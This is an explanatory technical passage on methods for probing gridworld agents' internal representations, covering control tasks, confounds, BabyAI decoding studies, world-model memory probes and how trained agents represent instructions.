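A probe with enough capacity can memorise the right answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Its probes predicted which of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb, each word was, using the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang arbitrarily gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels and kept it wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these labels only by memorising which word had which label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

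| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP could have reached its accuracy mostly by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer reduced this problem with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, did not reliably help.

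In a gridworld, a researcher could give each arrangement of the ball and key an arbitrary label, "left" or "right", and reuse it whenever that arrangement came up. Another kind of control tests whether a probe is relying on the agent's own position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in activations from different points in a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning are more likely to succeed, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the model was. One control gives all activations from the same point a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same point, so a probe can beat it only by using something other than position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat the shuffled control.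 For an agent in a room, the equivalent is to shuffle the target labels among steps at which the agent is in the same cell and facing the same way.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI systems, still presents selectivity as a check on probes, but the measure has had critics for years. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixed random labels may create a trivial task, unlike real language, that is best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help a probe learn random labels. This concern applies to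 gridworlds too. If an agent's activations clearly distinguish every arrangement of objects, a probe can easily learn arbitrary labels, and selectivity falls because the activations are so detailed.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, instead of by accuracy. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule to get the labels right requires more bits, so the score penalises memorisation.

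Researchers can also vary the probe's size. When Arghal and colleagues tried to decode a language model's next ten moves, they worried that the probe might be solving the maze itself. If so, larger probes should have done consistently better, but a two-layer probe often beat a four-layer one. They also made each probe predict all ten moves at once, so that it could not use its early guesses to work out the later ones.

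### Held-out placements

A more direct test for memorisation is to use arrangements of objects that are absent from the probe's training data. The researcher should hold out whole episodes, because consecutive steps are nearly identical and splitting steps at random would put near-copies of the training data into the test set. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels.

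In a small room, training and test episodes may still share the same arrangement, so it is better to hold out combinations of object positions. For example, the training data could include episodes with the ball in the top left corner and episodes with the key in the bottom right corner, but none with both. Holding out a cell entirely would be an unfair test of a probe that has one output class per cell, because it would have no training examples of that class.

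To measure memorisation with a control task, the researcher needs a different test set, made up of arrangements that also appeared in training. No probe can predict an arbitrary label for an arrangement it has never seen, so every probe would score about 50% on held-out arrangements.

Researchers can also hold out combinations of colour and shape. Spilsbury and Ilin left six objects out of the training instructions: red balls, green boxes, blue keys, purple balls, grey boxes and yellow keys. Each colour and shape still appeared in other combinations. They trained several networks to mark the cell containing the target. One used FiLM, a common method in which the instruction rescales the network's visual features. It scored 0.983 on familiar combinations and 0.015 on the held-out ones, using a version of the F1 score. A transformer's score fell only from 1.000 to 0.799. Without a test on the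 held-out objects, the FiLM network would have seemed to have learned "red" and "ball" separately. A probe trained on a narrow set of objects could be misleading in the same way.

### Colour and position

MiniGrid's goal square is always green, so a probe trained to find it may be finding anything green. Adding green balls and keys to the test rooms would show whether it is. The two-by-two design has a similar weakness, because red always goes with the ball and blue with the key. Adding red keys and blue balls fixes this.

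A fixed goal position causes more trouble. In DistShift, the agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach a goal in the top right corner without stepping into lava. According to Farama's *Dist Shift* page, it is meant to test generalisation, with one variant for training and a slightly different one for testing. But the goal is in the same corner in both, so an agent that has only learned to reach that corner could pass.

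*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) trains policies in the form of decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, here on the objects in a 3 × 3 view. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) reports that these trees average about 50 nodes, small enough for a person to read. The DistShift tree earned an average reward of 0.939, close to the 0.951 of an ordinary neural network, yet it had no rule for finding the goal. It had learned only to keep an empty cell on its left, which made it follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava.

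When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. The neural networks failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this by reading their weights. A new tree trained with random positions learned to recognise the goal square and walk into it, and it solved the randomised rooms.

A probe trained to predict the goal's cell from the original DistShift agent's activations would score 100% even if it ignored them, because the goal is always in the same cell. Predicting the goal's direction relative to the agent has a similar problem. With a fixed goal, that direction depends only on the agent's position and heading, so the probe could succeed by decoding those. Other environments have the same weakness. The documentation for MiniHack, which includes versions of some MiniGrid tasks, describes LavaCrossing and SimpleCrossing as tasks of reaching a goal in the opposite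 corner. To probe for the goal's location, the researcher needs to randomise it, as Four Rooms does.

### The next action

If the target is on the left, the agent will often turn left next. A probe that seems to detect the target may instead be detecting the agent's next action, which every policy has to compute. Arghal and colleagues decoded a language model's next move with 66.5% accuracy after it had finished reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

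The room in the two-by-two design avoids the problem at first. The shortest way to face either object is to step forward three times, turn, and step forward once more, which takes five actions. Turning first would take at least six. If the agent takes the shortest route, its first three actions are the same in all four conditions, so a probe that finds the target's side during those steps can't be reading the next action. It could still be reading the turn the agent plans to make on its fourth action. A wall that forces the agent to turn right first to reach a target on its left can separate the target's side from the planned turn.

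In rooms where the researcher can't arrange this, they can compare only steps at which the agent takes the same action. If the probe can still distinguish left targets from right ones, the next action doesn't explain its success. Training a separate probe to predict the action is also useful. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) did this for Atari games in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, using linear probes to predict an expert player's actions. They wanted to compare training methods, but the same kind of probe can show how much the next action reveals about the target's location.

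### Why the agent should have to say "done"

Careful probing is of little use if the agent never needed to know its target. In BabyAI's usual levels, the agent succeeds as soon as it reaches the right object and receives no direct penalty for visiting wrong ones first. Farama's *Go To Door* page for BabyAI, for example, lists the "done" action as unused. An agent can therefore ignore the instruction and visit every object until the episode ends.

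In the two-by-two room, an agent that ignores the instruction loses very little reward. Suppose the limit is 64 steps and the agent always goes to the ball first. It reaches the ball in five actions and, if the episode hasn't ended, turns round and reaches the key in four more. Its reward is 1 − 0.9 × 5/64 = 0.93 when the ball is the target and 1 − 0.9 × 9/64 = 0.87 when the key is. It succeeds every time and earns 0.90 on average, compared with 0.93 for an agent that follows the instruction. This difference of 0.03 would be its only incentive during training to use the text.

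Spilsbury and Ilin closed this loophole by requiring the agent to perform "done" while facing the target. Performing it in front of the wrong object ended the episode with no reward. An agent that always chooses the ball now fails half the time. Counting the extra step for "done", it averages a reward of 0.46, while an agent that follows the instruction earns 0.92. The gain from following the instruction is about 16 times as large as before.

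The rule works only if a wrong "done" ends the episode. Otherwise, the agent could perform "done" at each object in turn. The Farama Foundation's page for Go To Object lists only two ways for an episode to end, success and running out of time, so researchers should check what a wrong "done" does in their installed version.

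## Decoding the grid from agents trained on BabyAI

Learning by imitation gives an agent a stronger incentive to follow its instruction than a reward given only at the end does. If the agent can't tell which object the bot it imitates is heading for, it will often predict the bot's next action wrongly, and training penalises every wrong prediction. In *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained BabyAI agents this way and then tried to reconstruct the whole grid from their activations. Studies from 2026 have used stronger tests, but this one is still worth examining closely because it used BabyAI itself and included most of the baselines needed to check its claims.

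### An agent that sees only the first layout

The agent is a transformer with six layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers. It reads an episode as a sequence of instruction words, layouts and actions, and learns to predict the bot's next action. Yun and colleagues trained two versions. With *g* for the instruction, *s*ₜ for the layout at step *t* and *a*ₜ for the action, the two versions estimate

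regular: *P*(*a*ₜ | *g*, *s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂, *a*₂, …, *s*ₜ)

blindfolded: *P*(*a*ₜ | *g*, *s*₁, *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)

Each layout gives the type and colour of every cell in the grid, so neither version is limited to MiniGrid's usual 7 × 7 view. The regular version receives a new layout after every action. The blindfolded version receives only the first layout, then relies on the instruction and a record of its own actions.

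The first layout and the actions determine the current layout exactly. An agent that sees only the first layout could therefore work out the current one by keeping track of its turns and steps. It could also complete the task without doing this, if it had memorised which sequences of actions usually follow which instructions and layouts. Yun and colleagues used probes to test whether the agent's activations encoded the current layout.

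Under strict blindfolding, the model had too little information to learn what the instructions meant, so in half of the training episodes Yun and colleagues also showed it the last layout before the agent finished. In GoToLocal, that layout shows the agent at or close to its target. They removed this help when they tested the agent, but they didn't probe a model trained without it, so it's unclear how much the results below depend on it.

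They recorded a million successful bot episodes on each of two levels. GoToLocal has a single room, 8 × 8 including the walls, with eight objects, one of which is the target. MiniBossLevel has a 9 × 9 grid divided into four rooms with lockable doors. Its instructions can have several parts, such as opening one of the doors and putting a key beside a ball.

A million episodes may cover much of what can happen in GoToLocal. Layouts should rarely repeat exactly, since there are more than 10¹³ ways to place an agent and eight different objects in 36 cells. But there are 18 kinds of object (six colours and three shapes), so an agent needs to cope with only 18 × 36 = 648 combinations of target and cell. Yun and colleagues held some of these out by keeping three of the 18 kinds out of training entirely and another twelve out of one quarter of the room. The remaining three could appear anywhere.

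They then tested navigation on 108 tasks, six for each kind of object, with a limit of 64 steps. The blindfolded agent did about as well as the regular one. On 512 MiniBossLevel tasks it succeeded less often, though both agents did far better than random actions. The held-out combinations applied to these navigation tests, but Yun and colleagues report no separate probe scores for them, so the decoding results below don't show whether the probes would work on an unfamiliar kind of object.

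### What the probe recovered

The probe was a two-layer MLP. It received one transformer layer's activations at the latest action and had to reconstruct the layout that this action produced. Yun and colleagues trained it on the same million episodes as the agent, taking one random step from each, and tested it on 100,000 other episodes. They left out the first step, where the blindfolded model's input contains the correct layout.

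They scored predictions of the agent's location by accuracy. For object types and colours they used mean average precision, which is better suited to a mostly empty grid. For balls, for example, one ranks the cells by the probe's predicted probability that they contain a ball. At each cell that does contain one, one calculates the percentage of cells up to and including that point that contain balls. The average of these percentages is the average precision for balls, and the mean over all types is the final score, with a maximum of 100. A second pair of scores covers only the 3 × 3 cells around the agent.

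These are the GoToLocal results, each from the layer that scored best:

| | Agent's location | Types, whole grid | Colours, whole grid | Types near agent | Colours near agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the first layout | 7.4 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 39.8 | 23.2 |
| Blindfolded, random weights | 10.2 | 24.4 | 19.7 | 47.8 | 31.8 |
| Blindfolded, trained without instructions | 88.1 | 44.3 | 21.4 | 62.0 | 40.9 |
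| Blindfolded | 99.5 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| Regular | 97.8 | 56.6 | 48.5 | 84.4 | 83.4 |

The probe succeeded most clearly at decoding the agent's location, which it got right 99.5% of the time. Copying the location from the first layout is right 7.4% of the time, when the agent is in its starting cell. Yun and colleagues also trained a probe on the agent's encoding of the first layout, before it enters the transformer. That probe reached 26.6%, so the transformer's layers must have combined the layout with the actions. In MiniBossLevel, the main probe reached 99.0%, compared with 19.1% for copying and 15.8% for random weights.

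It is less clear how the network makes this possible. It might update the agent's position after every action. Or it might plan a complete route from the first layout and then track only the agent's progress along it, in which case an MLP could compute the position from the route and the progress. Yun and colleagues did not use a linear probe or train the same MLP on the raw first layout and list of actions, though either would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

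### Objects that never moved

The probe decodes objects less accurately than copying the first layout would. It scores 64.4 for types across the whole grid, compared with 24.4 for random weights and 82.2 for copying. In GoToLocal the agent doesn't need to move anything, so the first layout is wrong almost only about the agent. Since the probe places the agent almost perfectly and still scores lower overall, it must do considerably worse than copying on the objects that didn't move.

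That doesn't mean the network ignored them. The blindfolded model receives the first layout compressed into a vector of 768 numbers, which may lose some detail or make it hard to decode. In the regular model, even a probe trained on the encoding of the *current* layout scored only 73.0 for types, below the 82.2 for copying an outdated layout. Copying uses the raw grid, so it avoids this compression. A fairer baseline is the probe on the encoded first layout, which scored 41.7 for types and 46.6 for colours. Probes on the transformer's activations scored about 20 points higher on both.

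Still, the whole-grid scores can't show that the network updates its representation of the objects, because almost nothing needed updating. The cells around the agent are better evidence, since that neighbourhood changes whenever the agent moves. There the blindfolded model scored 75.2 for types, compared with 39.8 for copying and 46.6 for the encoded first layout. Scoring that high requires activations that reflect both the agent's current position and what is near it.

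MiniBossLevel might have been a better test of updating, because agents there open doors and carry objects. The blindfolded model scored 61.6 for types across the grid, again below the 78.5 for copying. For colours it scored 41.1, only about nine points above a model with random weights and less than half the score for copying. In this harder level, the agent's location is the only one of the five facts that the probe recovered almost completely.

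### Training without instructions

Yun and colleagues also trained both models without any instructions. These models can't determine where to go, but they can still learn which actions the bot tends to take. In the blindfolded model, location accuracy fell from 99.5% to 88.1%, and the colour score from 67.4 to 21.4, barely above the 19.7 for random weights.

Colour affects the bot's behaviour only through the instruction. The bot walks round a red ball exactly as it walks round a blue one, so a model that never sees an instruction gains nothing from keeping colour information. This explains the loss of colour better than Yun and colleagues' suggestion that colour information occurs only in the instructions, because the first layout also gives every object's colour, and both models received it.

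Colour words in the instruction could explain only a small part of the gap. An instruction like "go to the red ball" gives the colour of one object out of eight and doesn't say where it is. For the score to rise by 46 points, the network must have kept the colours of many objects from the layout.

The regular model receives the agent's current location at every step, with or without instructions, yet its location accuracy fell from 97.8% to 72.2% when it trained without them. The network therefore preserved the location information less well when it had no instruction to follow.

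In a smaller experiment, Yun and colleagues removed the layouts as well. They recorded 10,000 episodes in a single fixed room and trained one model on the actions alone and another on the actions and instructions. The instructions hardly improved the probe's predictions of which nearby cells were occupied (88.1 compared with 87.1). They helped slightly more with the types (61.3 compared with 55.8) and colours (45.1 compared with 42.4) of nearby objects. These last two gaps, of three to six points, are small next to the effect in the main experiment, though Yun and colleagues call them large. Since the room never changed, these models could also have learned its contents during training instead of tracking anything.

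### What is left about goals

The instruction experiment shows that having a target to find changes what a network learns to encode. But it compares networks with different training, so it doesn't show what happens inside one trained network when its instruction changes from "go to the red ball" to "go to the blue key". It also doesn't show how the activations encode the instruction itself.

None of the five scores distinguishes the target from other objects, so they can't show whether the network encodes the red ball as its goal or only encodes the layout of the room. The high colour score in the blindfolded model at least suggests that it encodes many objects besides the target.

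The whole-grid scores would penalise a network for concentrating on its goal. If the regular model kept the target and the cells around the agent but discarded the other seven objects, it would have all it needs to choose the next action, yet it would score low across the whole grid and high near the agent. The regular model does have this pattern, scoring 56.6 for types across the grid and 84.4 near the agent, and its upper layers contain less information about the whole grid than its lower ones. Yun and colleagues suggest that the upper layers mainly choose actions. However, a network that had lost track of the target as well as the other objects would produce the same pattern.

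Scoring the target's cell separately from the cells of the other seven objects would distinguish these cases without retraining the agent. Arghal and colleagues later gave the goal its own label when they probed a language model, but the goal in their grids is its own type of cell, so the probe didn't have to tell a target from similar objects. In BabyAI, the comparison should also include pairs of episodes with the same layout but different instructions, because the bot may spend more time near its target, which would make that cell easier to decode.

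Yun and colleagues also did not intervene on the network's internals. They cite the blindfolded agent's good navigation as evidence that it uses the decoded information, but an agent that had memorised routes could navigate well too. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), which proposes a definition of a "world model", calls interventions an important check. Yun and colleagues also did not compare their two-layer probe with a simpler one.

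### Remembering objects out of sight

*Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, October 2026), a study of object memory, shows how much that comparison can matter. It probes FloWM, a world model (a network trained to predict what the camera will see after each action), in a room built in Miniworld, MiniGrid's 3D companion. Six coloured blocks slide across the floor and bounce off the walls while an agent moves around. FloWM first receives 70 camera frames along with the agent's actions, then 70 more actions with no frames. At each of these later steps, a probe has to predict the exact cell that contains each block.

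FloWM's memory is a map of 33 × 33 cells centred on the agent, with 256 numbers in each cell. It has five copies of the map, one for stationary blocks and one for each of the four directions a block can move. McMillen and Yilmaz read this memory with two probes. The first is linear and scores each cell using only that cell's numbers, with 1,282 weights for each colour of block. The second is a convolutional network that takes the whole map as input and has 7.06 million weights per colour, more than half as many as FloWM has.

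For blocks within the camera's field of view, the two probes were almost equally accurate, at 95.7% and 96.5%. For blocks outside it, the small probe found 66.1% and the large one 88.6%. So about a quarter of the out-of-view blocks that the large probe found required information from neighbouring cells or a nonlinear combination of features. McMillen and Yilmaz conclude that in these cases the probe computes part of the answer. They also point out that the probes differ in both size and how much of the map they receive, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

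Some of McMillen and Yilmaz's other results work as controls. Sixteen blocks never appeared in the first 70 frames, and FloWM scored only 2.2% on those blocks out of view, so the large probe can't do much when the memory holds no information about a block. But when they trained probes of this kind on blocks with more varied speeds and directions, the probes reached 93% on the training videos and only 6.2% on new ones, so they had almost purely memorised the training videos. The study has no random-weights baseline and covers only one environment and one released model.

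FloWM also scored 7.5 points higher on blocks in the camera's field of view than on those outside it, even when the blocks had been out of sight for equally long. The model received no frames at this stage, so it had no new evidence about either group. McMillen and Yilmaz think the gap arises because FloWM generates the frame it expects and writes it back into its memory. A probe's score can therefore improve because a network has reprocessed its own prediction.

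The study doesn't change what is known about goals, because no block is a target and FloWM predicts the results of actions without choosing any. It does give a reason to treat Yun and colleagues' MLP results with more caution, particularly for objects, whose scores were well below perfect even with that probe. The results for the agent's location are more reliable, because the same probe failed with random weights and with the encoded first layout.

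### Other studies from 2026

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents to reach a target in XLand-MiniGrid. The agent sees a 5 × 5 section of a 7 × 7 grid and has to pick up a red ball and leave a green key alone. The target is always the red ball, so the agent gets no instruction. An LSTM, a network that carries a state from each step to the next, succeeded in 95.0% of episodes on new maps. Another LSTM, whose state Reveron-Fonseca erased before every step in both training and testing, succeeded in 67.0%.

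The LSTM used its memory largely as a clock, which is useful because the reward shrinks with time and the episode stops after 32 steps. When Reveron-Fonseca gave the network with the erased state the number of steps that had passed, its success rate rose to 91.5%. A linear probe could also read the step number from the normal LSTM's state with an *R*² of 0.84, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. A probe on an untrained LSTM's state reached 0.52, and one on the current observation alone scored below 0. Reveron-Fonseca didn't probe for the ball's location, and leaves open whether the LSTM's small remaining advantage comes from remembering the scene or from keeping better time.

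A probe could therefore predict such an agent's distance from the target fairly well from the step number alone, since later steps in a successful episode tend to be closer to the target. Comparing only steps with the same number would prevent this.

Fang (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, trained a small world model on the experience of an agent acting at random in MiniGrid's Empty environment. There was no reward, so nothing in the training could have made the goal square special. A linear probe decoded which of four directions the agent was facing with 64.7% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for an untrained encoder and 25% for guessing. The untrained encoder probably does so well because the agent always starts in the same corner and random movement keeps it nearby, so the walls in view reveal its direction.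 Position was harder to decode, with an *R*² of about 0.30 for the vertical coordinate, averaged over three training runs. Learning to predict the effects of actions thus added only a little to the information already in the input. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) returns to agents trained on BabyAI, but studies how they represent instructions.

The closest match to the blindfolded agent comes from outside gridworlds. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined a 48-layer transformer that earlier researchers had trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan. It predicts the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. Like the blindfolded agent, it never receives an update on its position. Beckmann and colleagues could decode the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6%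 of intersections.

They then changed the activations. In one test, they shifted the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next move in at least one of the scenes tried was the one that would reach the destination from the new position. This is a lenient standard, but the result does show that the model acts on the encoded position.

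They also found what they call a goal compass, a part of the residual stream that encodes the direction from the current intersection to the destination. To find it, they sorted rides into 16 groups by that direction, averaged the activations in each group, and found the plane containing the averages. They could read the direction from the compass with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it over the next 12 moves with a median deviation of 18.1 degrees as well. When they removed the compass, the model still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. A separate direction in the activations controlled how directly the taxi traveled, from extreme wandering to nearly the shortest path.

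In this model, knowledge of the streets and heading for the destination depend on different information, and removing the information used for heading leaves the knowledge of the streets largely intact. Yun and colleagues probed only for the equivalent of that knowledge. The taxi model's task is also easier in one respect, because its input names the destination directly. A BabyAI agent told to "go to the red ball" has to find the ball in the layout before it can represent the ball's direction.

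## How trained agents represent BabyAI instructions

A BabyAI agent told to find the red ball has to turn the words "red" and "ball" into a representation it can compare with the objects in the room. It could learn "red ball" as a single item, one of 18 combinations of colour and type. Or it could represent "red" and "ball" separately and combine them, so that the same "red" also helps it find a red key. Both methods work for objects named in its training instructions, but they give different results when the agent has to find a red ball and no training instruction mentioned one.

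### Comparing an agent with language models

In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (January 2026), Milano and Nolfi trained a network to imitate demonstrations of three tasks: going to an object, picking it up, and escaping from it. They combined six phrases ("go to", "move towards", "pick up", "escape from", "stay away" and "avoid") with 18 objects to make 108 instructions. Ten copies of the network with different starting weights learned from 10,000 demonstrations. They succeeded in up to 95% of the escape episodes and 85% of the others, whichever synonym the instruction used.

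The network processes an instruction in five steps:

1. It looks up a vector of 100 numbers for each word. These vectors get their meaning only from learning to act.
2. A small transformer combines the word vectors into one sentence vector of 128 numbers.
3. A separate image network turns the agent's current view into visual features.
4. An attention step weights those features by how well they match the sentence vector.
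5. An MLP uses the result to choose one of six actions.

Milano and Nolfi compared the sentence vectors from step 2 with those of language models and vision-language models. The network computes these vectors without using the image, so "go to the red ball" produces the same vector in every room. That vector can encode the content of the instruction, but not the ball's location. The network can only link the instruction to a target in a particular room from step 4 onwards, and the comparison doesn't cover those steps.

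The measure is called precision at *k*, or P@*k*. For each instruction, one lists the *k* other instructions with the most similar vectors in the agent, makes the same list for a language model, and calculates

P@*k* = (number of instructions on both lists) / *k*

For example, if *k* is 3 and the two lists for "go to the red ball" share two instructions, the score is 0.67. The final score is the average over all 108 instructions. These are the results:

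| Compared with the agent | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (language model) | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek (language model) | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Qwen (language model) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| BLIP (images and captions) | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| BERT (older language model) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| CLIP (images and captions) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
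| Random vectors | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The paper's figures are not entirely consistent. Its abstract gives 0.70 to 0.73 for the best matches at *k* = 15, but its discussion gives 0.49 to 0.67. Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen match one another at 0.83 to 0.93.

The alignment that Milano and Nolfi call robust may be coarse, judging by the scores at smaller *k*. Suppose the agent and a language model agreed on which 21 instructions were closest to a given one, but ordered those 21 independently. P@*k* would then be *k*/21, or 0.05, 0.24, 0.48 and 0.71, which is very close to the scores for the top three models. The instructions do form groups of about this size, because each one shares its phrase with 17 others and its colour with 17 others. The agent and the language models may therefore agree on broad groups, such as all the "pick up" instructions, but on little within them.

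"Go to the red ball" and "move towards the red ball" set the same goal. If such synonyms were nearest neighbours in both models, these 36 instructions alone would raise P@1 to at least 0.33. P@1 is only about 0.05, so for most of the 36, some other instruction must be closer than the synonym in the agent or the language model.

Milano and Nolfi also rotated the agent's vectors to fit each model's as closely as possible and measured the remaining mismatch. It was about 1.0 for random vectors, 0.75 to 0.80 for the three language models, and above 0.85 for BLIP, although BLIP had matched the language models on P@15.

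The random vectors and a test that shuffled the instructions show that the alignment isn't due to chance, but they don't show how much of it comes from the instructions sharing words. Comparing the language models with an untrained copy of the agent's sentence network, or with a count of shared words, would help measure that.

### What similarity can show about goals

The language models in this comparison had no environment to act in, so the fact that the agent organises instructions similarly can't show that it has a goal. Milano and Nolfi acknowledge that their measures don't directly test whether two representations serve the same function.

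Work on other similarity measures supports this caution. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular measures amount to comparing the best linear decoders for two networks, so they capture what can be decoded from a network, not what it uses. In experiments in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), networks with a similarity near 1.0 almost always performed similarly, but networks with low similarity often did too. The agent's low match with CLIP is therefore weak evidence that the two treat instructions differently. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzes simple linear networks mathematically and finds that one common measure reliably tracks function only when constraints force the networks into a unique representation.

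A better test would keep the room fixed and change only the instruction. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) does this for robot-control models, using 256 scenes that each contain several possible targets. It labels image patches on the named object as targets and patches on the other candidates as non-targets, so the labels change with the instruction. In BabyAI, grid cells could replace the patches.

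Even a good result on that test would not show that the network uses the information. In *STAGE* (2026), a linear probe could read the instructed target from the activations of OpenVLA, another robot-control model. The researchers then patched in activations from an instruction that named a different target. In 100 examples, this moved the robot's action towards the one for the new target only 37% of the time. They describe this check, which covers only one layer, as preliminary.

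### Matching colour and type separately

In 2022, Spilsbury and Ilin built an agent for GoToLocal that has to treat "red" and "ball" separately. It gives every cell in the grid a score for how well its object fits the instruction:

score = ∏ₐ σ(α Σ_w sim(*a*, *w*) + β)

Here *a* stands for each attribute of the object, such as its colour or type, and *w* for each word in the instruction. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between the learned vectors for the attribute and the word. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α and β are learned.

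Consider "go to the red ball". Assume that training has worked perfectly, so that the similarity is 1 between "red" and the colour red, 1 between "ball" and the type ball, and 0 for all other pairs in the room. With α = 10 and β = −5, chosen here for illustration, the scores are:

| Object | Colour | Type | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| Red key | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
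| Blue ball | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Blue key | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |

Multiplying the scores means an object has to match in both colour and type. The training instructions never mentioned red balls, but the agent could still learn "red" from red keys and boxes, and "ball" from balls of other colours.

The sparsity comes from a penalty on the similarities between words and attributes, which pushes a similarity towards zero unless the task needs it. Without this penalty, the model also linked words to unrelated attributes, such as "box" to blue. Spilsbury and Ilin tested the two ideas separately, using their version of the F1 score for finding the target's cell:

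| Design | Familiar objects | Held-out objects |
|---|---|---|
| Separate matching and sparsity | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Separate matching only | 0.891 | 0.739 |
| Sparsity only | 0.974 | 0.069 |

Sparsity barely helps on held-out objects if the model treats colour and type as one unit. Matching them separately contributes most to performance on these objects, and sparsity makes the matching reliable.

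The demonstrations don't label the target object, so the model has to infer it from how successful episodes end, with the agent facing the target. Spilsbury and Ilin trained the model to predict whether a final layout matched an instruction, alongside a small network that learned to pick out the cell the agent was facing. They then froze the model and trained a planner that spreads value outwards from cells the model scores highly, so that the agent can reach them. With 50 demonstrations per instruction, the agent did about as well as ordinary networks at their best, a level those networks usually needed 2,500 to reach.

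The input makes the task much easier. It shows the agent the whole grid and already separates colour from type, so the agent doesn't have to discover that objects have these attributes. The formula also ignores word order, so if an instruction named a red ball and a blue key, it would give high scores to blue balls and red keys as well. Spilsbury and Ilin acknowledge that their method does not work for instructions with more than one goal.

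### LISA's skill codes

In *LISA*, Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues (2022) worked on BabyAI's longer instructions, such as visiting a box and a purple door and then a grey door. They wanted the agent to split each instruction into reusable skills without being told where one skill ended and the next began.

LISA has two parts, a skill predictor and a policy. The skill predictor receives the instruction and the observations so far, and outputs a vector. LISA replaces this vector with the nearest one in a codebook, a learned list of 20 or 50 vectors, called codes, in the BabyAI experiments. The policy then acts for ten steps using that code and its recent observations, before the predictor runs again. Because the policy never receives the instruction, all its information about the task has to come from the code.

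LISA helped most when demonstrations were scarce. With 1,000 demonstrations, it succeeded on 59.4% of GoToSeq tasks, compared with 49.3% for a similar transformer that read the whole instruction directly. On BossLevel, the figures were 49.1% and 44.5%. With 100,000 demonstrations, the other transformer did slightly better on BossLevel, at 72.0% to LISA's 69.8%.

To find out what the codes meant, Garg and colleagues counted the words in the instructions the agent was following when it used each code. On BossLevel, some codes appeared more often with certain words. But the method counts every word in an instruction toward every code used in that episode. In the example above, "purple" and "door" would also be counted toward a code for approaching the box. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the counts are noisy, particularly in BabyAI, where many instructions share the same few words.

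A code may also stand for something other than an object, and word counts can't rule this out. The GoToSeq agent had 20 codes, too few to give each of the 24 combinations of colour and type (including doors) its own code. Since the predictor's input includes the room, a code could mean "the next target is on the left", and the policy could follow it without any information about colour.

The evidence from a simulated robot arm is stronger. One code was associated with the words for closing a drawer, and when Garg and colleagues fixed that code for a whole episode, the arm usually closed the drawer. The code controlled behaviour, but it represented a whole task. They had also hoped that after training on "move black mug right" and "move white mug down", they would find codes for colours and directions that could be combined to handle "move white mug right", but they did not observe this.

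Later work found that training could also leave many of the codes unused. *Rethinking Mutual Information for Language Conditioned Skill Discovery on Imitation Learning* (Ju, Yang and colleagues, 2024) retrained LISA on the robot tasks and found that LISA used only two codes. It succeeded 6.7% of the time in a setting where Garg and colleagues had reported 66.7%. A LISA-style predictor with a different policy also used only a small part of its codebook on BossLevel. Ju and colleagues increased the number of codes in use by resetting underused ones and training a second network to recover the instruction from the codes.

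### Built-in and learned codes

In Spilsbury and Ilin's agent, the instruction can affect the actions only through the scores for each cell, so the designers know without any patching that the agent uses this goal representation. The agent's success shows that separate codes for colour and type are sufficient for GoToLocal, even with unfamiliar combinations, but not that an ordinary network would develop such codes from the same training.

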